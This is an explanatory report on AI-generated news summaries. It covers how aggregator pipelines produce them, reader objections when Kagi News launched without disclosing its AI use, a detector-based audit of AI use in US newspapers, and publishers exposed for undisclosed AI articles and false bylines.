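# Undisclosed AI-generated news summaries: why readers object when a news product does not say that an AI wrote the text

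## What is an AI-written news summary, and when is it undisclosed?

An AI-written news summary is a short text that a large language model (LLM) writes from articles that people reported and wrote. An LLM is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. These summaries appear mostly in news aggregators, which are websites, apps or email newsletters that gather news from many publishers in one place.

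Automatic news summaries are older than today's LLMs. *NSTM* (Bambrick, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at the financial data company Bloomberg, where a search for news about the United Kingdom returned about 10,000 articles on a typical day. To make such results manageable, the system grouped related articles and condensed them into short points. LLMs have since made it practical to write whole paragraphs for very small audiences. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that the local news company Patch runs AI newsletters in 14,000 communities, and that its software starts generating a town's newsletter once one person signs up.

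Readers often cannot tell from the prose whether an AI wrote it, so they depend on the publisher to say. Disclosure is any statement to readers that the publisher used AI, wherever it appears. A label is a disclosure attached to the item it describes.

### From feed to article

Most of these products start from feeds. A feed is a machine-readable list of a publisher's new articles, usually in the RSS format, which software can fetch at regular intervals. Publishers decide how much of each article to include. Under the RSS Advisory Board's *RSS 2.0 Specification* (2005), an item may contain the full text, a synopsis with a link to the full story, or only a title. Kagi, the search company behind the aggregator Kagi News, reads thousands of feeds and notes that some include full articles and others only titles or summaries. It does not scrape publishers' websites for the missing text. Other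 systems follow the links. The pipeline in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) takes each article's address from the feed, collects the web page's text and sends it to an OpenAI model.

The software then groups items about the same event. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares embeddings to group related news and remove duplicates. *NTS-CoT* (2026) also has an LLM compare each new item with each of its near neighbours and judge whether the two describe the same event. The size of the group is then used to measure the event's prominence, and the most frequent date in the group becomes the event's date. *PolicyStory* (2025), a system for Indian policy news, sorts articles into themes using only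 the title and first paragraph. Grouping mistakes carry over into the summary. For example, if the software puts two different warehouse fires in one group, the model may describe a single fire with details from both.

Next, the software gives the model the group's text and a set of instructions, called a prompt. The prompt in *ORACLE* (2025) calls for a complete, factual report that includes names, dates, figures and policy changes but no evaluation. If the group is too long for the model to take in at once, ORACLE splits it into chunks, summarises each one and then summarises the summaries, so the final text is at least two steps from the reporting.

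The model now generates the summary by producing likely text based on its input and what it learned in training, rather than by copying facts one at a time. It can therefore write a claim that none of the articles contains. When a model makes a statement that its sources do not support, the statement is called a hallucination.

The software adds citations after the text is written, or along with it. It already has the articles' addresses, so it can attach working links without relying on the model to generate them. A working link shows that an article was in the group, but not that it supports the sentence next to it. Some products also translate their summaries. Kagi generates each story in the language of its sources, translates it with its own tool and publishes once a day at around noon UTC. According to Kagi's help page, the refresh takes about 30 minutes and readers can choose among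 25 languages. That leaves little time for anyone to read everything before publication.

People take part in this process mostly at the start, when they choose the feeds (Kagi accepts proposals from the public) and write one prompt for all the stories. Grouping, generation and translation can all run unattended. Products differ most in whether they have human review, in which a person checks the text before publication. AllSides, a US site that compares coverage from across the political spectrum, uses AI to draft some of its news summaries. Its editors then verify and edit the drafts, and they "remain responsible for the quality of whatever they publish". That is a statement of editorial responsibility, in which a named person or organisation agrees to answer for what it publishes.

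Other checks are weaker. PolicyStory's developers read 20 articles from each topic by hand, which is a reasonable test of the system but doesn't catch errors in the articles they didn't read. The news app Particle uses AI to check its text. *Particle's way to reduce errors in AI news reporting* (onut, 2025) quotes the company's account of a "Reality Check", in which the AI compares a generated headline with its sources and can fail it. Poynter, a US journalism institute, wrote its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) for newsrooms to adapt. The template allows some AI text to be published without prior review if the editorial team regularly monitors the tool, but such monitoring finds mistakes after readers have seen them.

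### Links, extracts and generated summaries

Readers easily confuse grouped links, extracts and AI summaries. A page of grouped links shows the publishers' own headlines, sorted by event. Software, perhaps even an LLM, may have sorted them, but the publishers wrote every word. An extract is a summary made of sentences copied from the articles. An AI summary is new text that an LLM has written from the articles.

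AI-written and human-written news can look much the same on a phone. Android Authority describes the "trending topics" cards in Google Discover, the personalised news feed in Google's phone app. Each card shows an AI-written title with an outlet's name and picture. Tapping the title opens an AI summary, while tapping the picture opens the outlet's article. The short format doesn't show whether an AI wrote the text either, since Newser had built up hundreds of thousands of news briefs before it began experimenting with a chatbot that writes them.

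A summary made of sentences copied from an article can still misrepresent it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, ran 16 extraction programs on 100 news articles and asked people to check the 1,600 summaries for problems. They found at least one in 30.3% of the summaries. The most common problem, at 15.4%, was a word such as "he" or "that" when the program had left out what it referred to. In 1.1% of the summaries, joining two fragments created a false meaning. For example, one article said that an Indian army team planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest, and that more than 200 climbers had died attempting the peak. A summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash".

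So an extract can leave a reader believing something that no source said, but it can't introduce a wrong name or action into a sentence it copies. Zhang and colleagues note that these are the most frequent errors in newly written summaries. Unlike an extract, an AI summary can state outright, in fluent prose, something that appears in none of its sources.

### An example with three feed items

Suppose an aggregator fetches three items about a bridge in Eastmere, an invented city.

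- The *Courier* supplies a full text: "The city closed Harbour Bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two steel supports. The city engineer said repairs would take at least six weeks."
- Coast Radio supplies a one-sentence synopsis: "Ferries will make twelve extra crossings a day from Wednesday."
- The *Ledger* supplies a bare headline: "Council had Harbour Bridge warning in March."

The software groups them correctly, and the model writes four sentences.

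| Sentence in the AI summary | Support in the feed items | What the model filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Eastmere closed Harbour Bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two steel supports. | *Courier* | Nothing |
| Repairs will take at least six weeks, and ferries will make twelve extra crossings a day. | *Courier* and Coast Radio | No new fact, but the engineer's estimate has become a certainty |
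| Engineers told the council in March that the supports were weakening, but councillors put off repairs to save money. | *Ledger*, only for a warning to the council in March | Who gave the warning, what it said, the delay and the motive |
| The closure has raised fresh concern about the city's ageing infrastructure. | None | The whole sentence |

The third sentence is the dangerous one. It accuses real officeholders of putting money before safety, and a model might write it because such claims often follow headlines like this one. The *Ledger*'s full article could report exactly that, but the model never received the article, so a correct guess would be luck. The link beside the sentence leads to a headline on the right subject, and a reader who stops there (the article may be behind a paywall) will take the claim as confirmed.

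A page of links would have shown the *Ledger*'s headline and left the question open. An extract would have had no *Ledger* sentence to copy. A more cautious AI summary could also have repeated the headline and added nothing, as models sometimes do. In April 2026, Kagi News (2026) summarised the departure of two executives from Fermi, a startup planning a power and data-centre campus in Texas. It attributed to *Fortune* only what was in the *Fortune* headline in its source list. However, the same item included a general lesson about data-centre ventures without attributing it to anyone, which is the fourth kind of remark in the table.

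### Degrees of disclosure

Publishers may, from most to least open, label every item, put the label behind a tap, post a notice on an "about" page, use a vague verb that doesn't mention AI, say nothing, or use a false human byline. This report calls the last three practices "undisclosed". A label behind a tap or a notice on an "about" page counts as disclosure, though a poor form of it, because it tells readers that AI wrote the text. Not everyone would draw the line there.

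Some news products tell readers when AI wrote or helped to write a summary. The small aggregator ovr.news is about as open as any. It puts an AI summary label on each article, and its *Why you can trust this* page names the model that writes the summaries and the services that translate them. AllSides puts a note on summaries that AI helped to draft. Fully automated products can be labelled too. News Machines, a newsletter about AI in journalism, describes a local newsroom that labelled its morning email, which GPT-4 and RSS feeds produced without human involvement.

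In Google Discover, the words "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" appear only after a reader taps "See more". MobileSyrup (2025) objected that even then the notice does not specify which part AI wrote. This matters because Google's AI was also rewriting headlines. 9to5Google found the title "Qi2 slows older Pixels" on its own article, which argued that faster wireless chargers make little difference. It complained that the hidden notice made the title look like the publisher's headline. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the title "US reverses foreign drone ban" appeared on an article that reported the opposite. Google says these are titles for trending topics, not headlines, but a reader scrolling past can't know that and will blame the outlet.

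One argument for disclosing AI authorship on an "about" page is that anyone who wants to know can find out, and that where AI writes everything, labeling each item is repetitive. A counterargument is that people won't look for the notice unless they already suspect something. People may also read the items somewhere that doesn't include the "about" page. Kagi's launch post now names AI, but the RSS feed in which Kagi News distributed its April 2026 summaries had no AI notice, so someone reading them in another app would see only the text and the source links.

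Publishers write that news is "distilled", "curated" or "summarised", verbs that also describe what human editors do. Kagi's post discloses AI use with the phrase "use AI to distill", but its help page says articles "get summarized and translated", which taken alone is not a disclosure. Defenders can fairly reply that readers wouldn't expect human translators to work in 25 languages every noon, but readers still have to infer that an AI wrote the text. The same is true of a warning that summaries may contain errors, since human summaries contain them too. A publisher may prefer to leave AI use unstated for fear of a trust penalty, the fall in trust or credibility ratings when readers learn that the same text was made with AI.

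In January 2025 the journalism publication Nieman Lab (2025) reported on Good Daily, a network of AI-generated local newsletters that had quietly spread to 355 US towns and cities. The newsletters did not disclose that AI wrote them, and Blum reports in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated 'local' newsletters* that Good Daily claimed the local community produced them. This was an exposure, meaning that someone other than the publisher discovered the undisclosed AI use. Where no reporter has investigated, a suspicious reader can try an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text.

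With **a false human byline**, the publisher misinforms the reader about who wrote the text. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, found that the site *Space Daily* had credited AI-generated articles to "Dr. Katherine Chen", a supposed former NASA engineer who does not exist. The site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, conceded that some of its bylines before May 2026 "did not identify real people" and that this was wrong. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, reported that by the end of September the company had stopped publishing across its network, at least temporarily. A false byline can also use a real person's name. Deck (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, described an investigation by the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn, which found that the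 author pages of at least three journalists at centraljersey.com listed stories they had not written and showed photographs of other people.

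## What did readers object to when Kagi News launched?

Kagi sells an ad-free search engine by subscription, which some customers pay for to get away from Google. On 30 September 2025, it launched Kagi News after a few months of public testing under the name Kite. Kagi's announcement promised a free daily briefing covering "everything important in just five minutes", but did not mention AI. By the next day, readers on the technology forum Hacker News had pointed out the omission, a Kagi employee had agreed with them, and the company had changed the post.

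### The announcement and the rewrite

The announcement said that "our system" reads thousands of feeds. The next sentence, as a Hacker News commenter quoted it, began "We then distill this massive information into one comprehensive daily briefing". It now begins "We then use AI to distill this massive information".

The original sentence went from "our system reads" to "we then distill", and a company with editors would also describe its work that way. One reader thought the product was "just some fancy RSS aggregator". The sentence wasn't false, and someone who knew the project could have guessed that software wrote the stories as well as reading the feeds.

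The only hint of AI use was in a paragraph about languages, which said that news stories "are generated" in the language of their sources. The commenter who first raised the matter noticed that word and found confirmation in the project's public code repository, where few people choosing a news app would look. A Kagi employee had replied there to a report of made-up information and mentioned "an LLM hallucination problem".

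Kagi's release notes of the same day also did not mention AI in their description of Kagi News. They described it as "a thoughtful daily press review" with "open-source curation by the Kagi community", and listed the parts of each story, from summary to timeline. The same notes named new AI models for Kagi's chatbot, so the company was not hiding its use of AI in general. Some commenters accused Kagi of sneaking the LLM in. The employee who replied gave no reason for the omission, and careless marketing copy would explain it just as well as a plan to mislead would.

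Kagi had posted two warnings about accuracy. One, at the bottom of the "about" page, read "Summaries may contain errors. Please verify important information." The other appeared briefly while the app loaded, and one defender pointed to it when others complained about transparency. But the line on the "about" page didn't mention AI, and a person deciding from the announcement whether to install the app would have seen neither warning. The commenter who had started the discussion later noticed the loading screen but still wanted the individual articles to make clear that an LLM had written them.

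A Kagi employee who had helped write the announcement replied, "That's a fair point," and added that the post would now "clearly mention that we use AI". Kagi has since adopted similar wording in its App Store listing, which says Kagi News "uses AI to read" the feeds.

The edit confused a later commenter, who told the first one to read the article because "AI is specifically mentioned". The first commenter replied that the mention hadn't been there the day before and linked to an archived copy. The post doesn't mention the change, so anyone who reads the current version and then the old discussion will find people complaining about an omission they can't see. A dated note at the end of the post would have prevented this confusion.

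The post still promises "five-minute complete understanding". When Kagi's founder, Vladimir Prelovac, told the forum he was not an LLM optimist, a commenter replied that "optimistic" would be a charitable description of that promise.

### What readers complained about

Several commenters who objected to the lack of disclosure did not object to the use of AI. One was "fine with it using AI" but felt "pretty icky" that the post hadn't said so. Another found the lack of openness "more distasteful" than the use of AI. A third would have accepted AI summaries "if they are marked as so" and called the omission a dark pattern, a design that tricks users. That commenter noted that even Google labels its AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results.

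Other readers asked why it mattered what produced the text, since people also make mistakes when they summarise. The best reply was that an LLM makes different mistakes. A reader who knows that a model wrote the summary can watch for invented details, which few people would look for in a human editor's digest. The commenter who started the discussion wanted to know whether the summaries were "just LLM output" or whether Kagi had "some human review process" that would justify more trust. Kagi still doesn't answer that question in its rewritten announcement.

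A defender argued that the citations solved the problem because a reader who noticed something odd could check the source. Another commenter pointed out that this catches only errors that sound wrong, since a reader will believe a false sentence that sounds right and never open the source. This is a good objection to relying on links, and it also applies to labels, because a reader who knows that an AI wrote a story still has to decide which sentences to check.

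Because Kagi explained so little, some readers judged Kagi News by their experience of chatbots. Some had asked a chatbot for a source and got a broken link, and one website owner reported that ChatGPT often sends visitors to pages that never existed. Other readers had to explain that Kagi gives the model known articles to work from. Another reader worried that whoever ran the LLM would learn people's reading habits, until someone pointed out that the model writes the summaries before the reader opens the app. A short description of the process in the announcement would have answered both worries.

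The product's name also raised readers' expectations. One commenter said that a site called "News" should offer stories that people had either gathered or "written and fact checked". Another suggested calling it "Kagi Vibes" instead. Even a self-described "major LLM optimist" wanted "a human eye" on a daily selection of news. Defenders replied that Google News had used older forms of AI to group stories for years, and that Kagi was "merely taking it one step further". Critics answered that Google News links to existing articles, whereas Kagi's model writes new ones. The critics are right that grouping stories is different from writing them. The complaint about the name is weaker, since plenty of aggregators have "news" in their names but no newsroom.

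Some readers also objected that publishers earned nothing from Kagi News. "No economic value is returned to the sources," wrote a paying customer who claimed to know the news business well. Another reader liked the product because it spared them the publishers' ad-filled pages, but thought this was unfair to the people who wrote the articles. They proposed adding $3 to $5 a month to the subscription to pay those writers, as music streaming services pay musicians. Others complained that readers had to open a menu to see all the sources, and that Kagi News didn't show journalists' names. Some argued that publishers lose little, because people who want a five-minute digest would never have spent hours on news sites.

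In a passage about permission, Kagi's announcement says it "respects publishers" by using only what they put in their feeds. But a publisher may have started its feed for people who follow the site in a feed reader, and might not agree to a rewritten version that gives readers less reason to visit.

Commenters also found errors on the first day:

- A science story listed three sources that were all the same article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached through Google News and the site Phys.org. Its "perspectives" section then contrasted two of them as though they were different accounts.
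- One user, who otherwise called the product "brilliant", had seen it merge four unrelated technical topics about four different companies. This is the grouping mistake that can make one fire out of two.
- A story cited a Reddit post that was only a link to a Reuters article. A Kagi employee explained that the system uses the title and text of the Reddit post, not the page it links to, so in such a case the model may have only a headline to work from.
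- The sports page was still previewing a match that had finished ten hours earlier, which is a cost of publishing once a day and not a fault of the model.

Some citations were to "common knowledge" instead of an article. One story cited it for an explanation of which sections of US law determine whether a state or the federal government commands the National Guard. A Kagi employee replied that the LLM sometimes needs to add context that the sources lack, such as historical background. Kagi marks these additions as common knowledge because "this generated content can't be validated against the original sources". The employee agreed that the National Guard rules were not common knowledge and said Kagi would work on adding real sources for such claims.

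This is an unusually clear admission that some of the text did not come from the news articles. It also seems to conflict with the same employee's statement that "we validate all content for accuracy", unless Kagi had some other way to check that text. The mark separated the model's additions from the reported facts, but people call something common knowledge when nobody needs to check it, so the phrase reassured readers about sentences that had no source. One commenter suggested dropping anything that Kagi couldn't support with a source.

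Finally, some readers did not want AI summaries, no matter how openly Kagi described them. A satisfied customer of Kagi's search engine wrote "Hard pass then" on learning that an LLM was involved, and wanted no more "AI slop". Another reader preferred extracts in the articles' own sentences. A few objected to all summaries, including those written by people, saying that they strip out context and leave nobody accountable for the result. One of them wrote that "we need better journalism, not better summarizing aggregators".

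### What the defenders said, and who was speaking

Many readers in the same discussion praised Kagi News. One tested it and reported that "pretty much every single sentence" cited an original article. A commenter "firmly on the side of 'AI' skepticism" still thought this "a very good use of the tech", because models are good at summarising text they are given. Another tried it and said it was more informative and less provocative than any news source they had seen since at least 2005. For such readers, the summaries removed the clickbait in the publishers' own headlines.

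The once-a-day schedule was probably the most popular feature. Reece (2025), a blogger, quoted that part of the announcement and commented "I love this approach", and a Hacker News reader called it "gold". One critic thought it was a way to cut costs. The service did turn out to be expensive to run. In July 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), Kagi temporarily removed translations from Kagi News because its free products had become so popular, leaving only English and the articles' original languages.

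Reactions elsewhere were friendlier. On launch day the opening post of *Kagi News App*, a discussion on the Mac Power Users forum, praised the app's "very clean, modern look and feel" and received 15 likes. It described "news articles" from a variety of sources that were "beautifully presented". That description would suit an app that displays publishers' own articles, but it doesn't show whether the writer knew that an LLM had written the ones in Kagi News.

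None of this shows how most readers feel. The Hacker News commenters were self-selected and unusually technical, and many pay for Kagi's search engine. Some were promoting their own news apps. They were probably more likely than other readers to recognise an LLM from the word "generated". They may also have been more forgiving of Kagi. One commenter suspected this and asked the others to imagine Google News doing the same thing. The App Store rating, 4.6 out of 5 from 87 people in a 2026 listing, has a similar weakness because people who dislike AI summaries may never install the app. The discussion is good evidence of what the objections are and how people argue for them, but only surveys can show how common the objections are.

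### What a label could fix

Kagi corrected its announcement, which is a form of disclosure but not a label on each story. The table gives the expected effect on each objection of clearly labeling every story as AI-written.

| Objection | What a label would do | What it would leave standing |
|---|---|---|
| Kagi didn't say that an AI wrote the stories | Answer the objection for anyone who sees the label | Doubt about why Kagi left it out |
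| Readers can't tell how far to trust the text | Warn them to look out for hallucinations | Which sentences are wrong, and whether a person checked them |
| "News" suggests human work | Correct the expectation | The wish for a human editor |
| Publishers receive no payment | Nothing | The whole objection |
| The stories contain errors and weak citations | Prompt some readers to check | The errors themselves |
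| Some readers don't want AI summaries | Let them avoid the stories | Subscribers' unhappiness that their fees help to pay for them |

A label fully addresses only the first objection, though many of the angriest readers cared most about that one. It would not help publishers. A more detailed label that also showed whether a person had checked the story would better address the second objection, but Kagi would have to disclose the answer even if readers disliked it.

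### The complaints that continued

Later users on Kagi's own feedback forum already know that an AI writes the stories, and they argue about its work. Kagi keeps a standing discussion there for reporting mistakes, *Content issues with Kagi News report them here*. An employee explained in it that the team reads all the reports but finds it hard to answer them individually. A fix "isn't something we can apply to a specific article after the fact", the employee wrote, so a false statement would stay in the story even if a user correctly reported it. The reports instead help to improve future stories.

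That changed on 30 April 2026, when Kagi announced story corrections. It now fixes errors that users report or that its own "continuous fact-checking" finds, puts a small notice on the story, and highlights the changed sentence when the reader returns. This does much more than the three words added to the announcement, because it corrects the story itself and informs people who read the earlier version. However, users or the fact-checking must still catch the error, and people who never reopen the story won't see the notice. In the same update, Kagi promised "less editorializing" and fewer filler phrases in serious news, which suggests that it had also found too many unattributed remarks in its summaries.

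Other reports were about simpler faults. In *Kagi News app summary cut off*, a user posted three examples of summaries that stopped mid-sentence or halfway through the name of a news source. In November 2026, Kagi announced that stories about the same event would no longer repeat each other across categories.

While Kagi News was still in testing, a Hacker News commenter asked whether any money went back to the original sources. Later, a user on the feedback forum who believed that AI summaries were "killing the internet" refused on moral grounds to use Kagi News unless publishers benefited in some way, and asked Kagi to document how it treated them fairly.

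The longest argument was over whether Kagi should produce AI news summaries at all. It took place in *Provide a plan without AI functionality*, a feature request from a customer willing to pay extra for a version of Kagi with no AI. Prelovac defended Kagi News as "the best way to consume news". He argued that news websites were full of ads, tracking and opinionated reporting, that Kagi News kept to the facts, and that comparing so many sources by hand would take hours. He challenged critics to give an example of something it had got wrong.

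Another paying customer later answered the challenge by pointing him to Kagi's own feedback page, where users were reporting inaccurate summaries, untrustworthy sources, and pictures that were misleading beneath a headline. The customer also disputed the idea behind the product, arguing that a good summary depends on the writer judging which facts matter, and that a model can't remove the opinions from opinionated articles by rewording them. They said a list of links to different outlets would let readers compare the accounts.

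The reports give the examples Prelovac asked for, but they don't show that Kagi News is less accurate than the websites he compared it with, because nobody in the exchange counted errors in either. The customer's point about judgement is harder to dismiss, although it also applies to human editors, and a hurried reader may reasonably prefer an imperfect summary to a long list of links.

Kagi has given people who dislike AI part of what they wanted. In July 2026 it added a setting that turns off the AI features in its search engine. The company admitted that this had taken a while because it didn't want to send a confusing message while still investing in AI elsewhere. For Kagi News, an employee suggested on the feedback forum that users could open the settings, hide every section of a story except "Sources", and read the publishers' articles from there.

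## How much AI-written news carries no label, and how is it discovered?

Researchers can't directly count AI-written articles that carry no label, so they estimate how many there are. They run a large number of articles through an AI detector and then check the flagged ones for disclosures.

### The audit of American newspapers

The main estimate for the United States comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. From a list of 6,175 newspaper websites, they kept the 1,528 that they could reach and that had working RSS feeds. Their software downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed about twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025. For a few newspapers, including the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, they used a library database instead. In total, they collected 186,507 articles.

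Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified every article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%. A mixed article might be a reporter's finished draft that AI polished or a short outline that AI expanded, and Pangram can't distinguish between the two.

| Group of articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
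| All articles | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| English-language articles | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| Opinion pieces in three national newspapers | 4.56% |
| News articles in the same three newspapers | 0.71% |

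AI use differs widely between large and small newspapers, although the circulation figures date mostly from 2019 and cover only half of the newspapers. Russell and colleagues suggest that this is because national newspapers have stricter rules and local ones have smaller staffs. AI use differs just as much between owners. Pangram flagged 20.9% of articles from Boone Newsmedia's papers and 13.4% from Advance Publications', but under 2% at four other groups.

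The three national newspapers in the last two rows are the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, and most of their authors were occasional guests, such as politicians and executives, who don't work under a newsroom's supervision.

To find out how often newspapers disclosed AI use, Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any mention of AI. Five articles mentioned it, all of them about the weather or the environment. One was an *Oregon Live* forecast with a note that AI had drafted it from National Weather Service information.

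With a sample of only 100 articles, the true share with a disclosure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Combined with the 5.2% figure, this suggests that about one article in 20 was wholly AI-generated and carried no disclosure. That estimate is rough because the sample took one article per newspaper, which gives heavy users of AI the same weight as light ones. Nobody checked the mixed articles for disclosures.

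The audit covers newspapers, not aggregators. But Russell and colleagues collected most of their articles from RSS feeds, which aggregators also use, so an AI summary may well summarize an article that AI wrote.

The figures are also more than a year old, though Russell and colleagues promised to keep adding articles to an online dashboard. Other sources suggest that AI news is growing. Dan Kennedy, who writes about local news on the blog Media Nation, noticed a "sudden uptick" in AI news sites around Boston in autumn 2026. A reporter at the *Lexington Observer* counted four AI networks covering the town. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes a network called Prism News that uses AI to rewrite local reporting in Michigan. A survey that starts from a list of established newspapers will miss most sites of this kind.

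### What a detector can and can't prove

Pangram's makers trained the model on texts that they knew people had written and texts that they knew an AI had written, until it could separate the two by their wording. It relies on style and doesn't look for a hidden mark or check a record of what ChatGPT has produced. When Russell and colleagues compared articles by the same reporters, the AI-generated ones named fewer people and places and used loftier language, and one reporter's had more than 11 times as many em dashes.

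Pangram's makers put the detector's false positive rate for news, the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags as AI-written, at about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. At that rate, the audit would contain about two such errors. The figure is the company's own, and four of the audit's seven authors work with the company, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*.

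The audit's data allow a rough check of Pangram's error rate. Russell and colleagues also tested older opinion pieces, and Pangram flagged only 0.1% of those from the last months of 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the same error rate would account for fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles that Pangram flagged in 2025. Local reporters may write differently from national columnists, so the rate could be higher for them, but it would have to be many times higher to undermine the main finding.

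A false positive rate of one in 1,000 is less reassuring for an individual writer. Suppose a newspaper group publishes 100,000 articles a year, 100 of them written by AI. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 human-written articles will produce about 200 flags, about half of them wrong. A wrongly flagged writer can't inspect the reasons for the score and has to prove innocence some other way, for instance with notes and earlier drafts.

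A comparison with a second detector, GPTZero, also shows that the overall estimate is more reliable than the verdict on a single article. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as human-written and 500 that it had classified as AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same result for 98.4% of the first group but only 78.4% of the second, probably because the two products treat mixed texts differently. If GPTZero were right in every disagreement and the same rates held for all the articles, more than one in five of the articles Pangram classified as AI-generated would be misclassified. The overall estimate would still fall only from 9.1% to about 8.6%, because GPTZero would add some articles as well as remove others.

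Even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used AI. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes two opinion pieces from August 2026. Pangram rated a Harvard professor's *Financial Times* column 79% AI, and the newspaper then added a note that AI had condensed the professor's own longer draft. Pangram also rated a *Wall Street Journal* piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller 100% AI. Druckenmiller readily agreed that he used AI but denied that it had written "the whole thing", and said the message was his.

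For these reasons, Russell and colleagues say they are studying trends and not accusing anyone, but they don't quite keep to this. They include a table of well-known guest writers whose pieces Pangram flagged, and they accuse two newspapers of breaking their own bans on AI based on one flagged article from each.

Detectors are also worse at judging short texts. When Russell and colleagues checked whether the quotations in AI-flagged articles were authentic, they tested only those longer than 50 words, because Pangram is less reliable on shorter passages. Many AI summaries are only a few sentences long, so detectors are least reliable on the kind of text that aggregators publish.

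### Publishers that were found out

Undisclosed AI articles have been exposed since at least January 2023, when the technology site CNET corrected 41 of the 77 AI-written stories it had been quietly publishing for months. That November, *Sports Illustrated* removed product reviews by authors with AI-generated portraits and blamed its supplier, AdVon Commerce, which insisted that people had written the reviews, according to PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*. In the later cases, publishers mostly reworked other people's news, which is closer to automated aggregation.

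Hoodline started in San Francisco in 2014 with human reporters. In 2023 it began filling its network of local sites with AI-generated articles under invented reporters' names, such as Sarah Kim and Jake Rodriguez. Gold, in *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles*, found that these reporters once had portraits and biographies too, including one that read "a long-time writer and a Bay Area Native". Much of the text was reworked from press releases, social media posts and other outlets' stories.

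Joshua Bote, a local reporter, revealed the practice. Zachary Chen, the chief executive of Hoodline's owner Impress3, then published a letter admitting it, according to Broke-Ass Stuart's *Hoodline caught using AI generated writers to make AI generated articles*. Chen argued that the AI articles would earn the money to hire experienced journalists. In April 2024 Hoodline announced a small "AI" badge beside each name. The portraits and biographies disappeared, and the company had the Internet Archive remove its saved copies, which Chen called outdated.

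Hoodline kept the invented names because Chen planned to turn them into AI newsreaders for short videos. Its articles therefore had both an AI label and a false byline. A notice at the foot of the site that AI "may assist in the background" made the disclosure even less clear.

Chen said that editors oversaw every article. One that they let through was about a man whom police had shot dead in a hotel raid near Miami. The local newspaper *Miami New Times* had broken the story after obtaining a prosecutor's memo. Hoodline's version credited the newspaper but said police had "mistakenly identified" the man as connected to an armed robbery. *Miami New Times*' *Robo-Reporting* points out that the memo left open whether he was connected. The robbery suspect had been staying in the man's room and using his car, and police had been looking into whether the man was involved. Like the third sentence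 about Harbour Bridge, Hoodline's claim was plausible and serious but wasn't in the source.

Quartz, a business news site, has published AI-written rewrites under one owner and apparently under a second. In January 2025, when G/O Media owned the site, TechCrunch's *Quartz has been quietly publishing AI generated news articles* (2025) counted 18 of them, each about 400 words long. One, about a plane crash in South Korea, drew on reporting by CNN and the Associated Press. The articles listed their sources only at the top, so readers couldn't tell which outlet had reported which fact. G/O Media confirmed that the AI newsroom existed and called it "purely experimental", but didn't comment on which tools it used.

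The Canadian company Redbrick bought Quartz later that year. In October 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that nearly all the site's daily news had the same person's byline. At least 52 articles appeared under that byline on 8 October, or about one every nine minutes over an eight-hour day, on subjects from dog breeds to the energy sector. Most of the site's output was rewrites. The author's page had no photograph, biography or email address.

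A detector called Made By Humans also rated one Quartz feature 100% AI-written. The number of articles is better evidence, because it is very unlikely that one person reported and wrote them all. But it doesn't show how much that person checks or changes.

Brown Brothers Media bought established publications with existing readerships. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across its sites. Former insiders told them the company had dismissed a large share of its writers. Readers saw articles by apparent journalists and experts, including a NASA engineer who did not exist. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month.

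The company deleted large amounts of material once the reporters started asking questions. In a reply that Tobitt reproduces, it said that it had stopped using invented bylines in May 2026, that AI now helped with "research and drafting", that human editors approved articles before publication, and that it disclosed its AI use in its editorial policies. But Harrison Dupré and Christian found articles that looked fully AI-generated under bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Some were personal essays, which a team would not normally write.

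Most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, and its articles often filled the top of Google News. Google gave the reporters, Harrison Dupré and Christian, only a general comment and took no lasting action that they could see. They reported that this appeared to change after they published their investigation on 17 September. Less than two weeks later, the company had stopped publishing.

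The Philadelphia and New Jersey sites ran stories under the names of real journalists who had left. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), who reported the Billy Penn investigation, spoke to Steven Bassin, a former sports reporter who had found his name on an October 2026 story about the footballer Lionel Messi. Bassin had left centraljersey.com almost four years earlier. Andrew Martins had not written for the group's newspapers since 2018, but his name was on a July 2026 story about the stock market. His own award-winning articles had vanished from the site. "My byline is incredibly important," said Martins, who was looking for work in journalism at the time.

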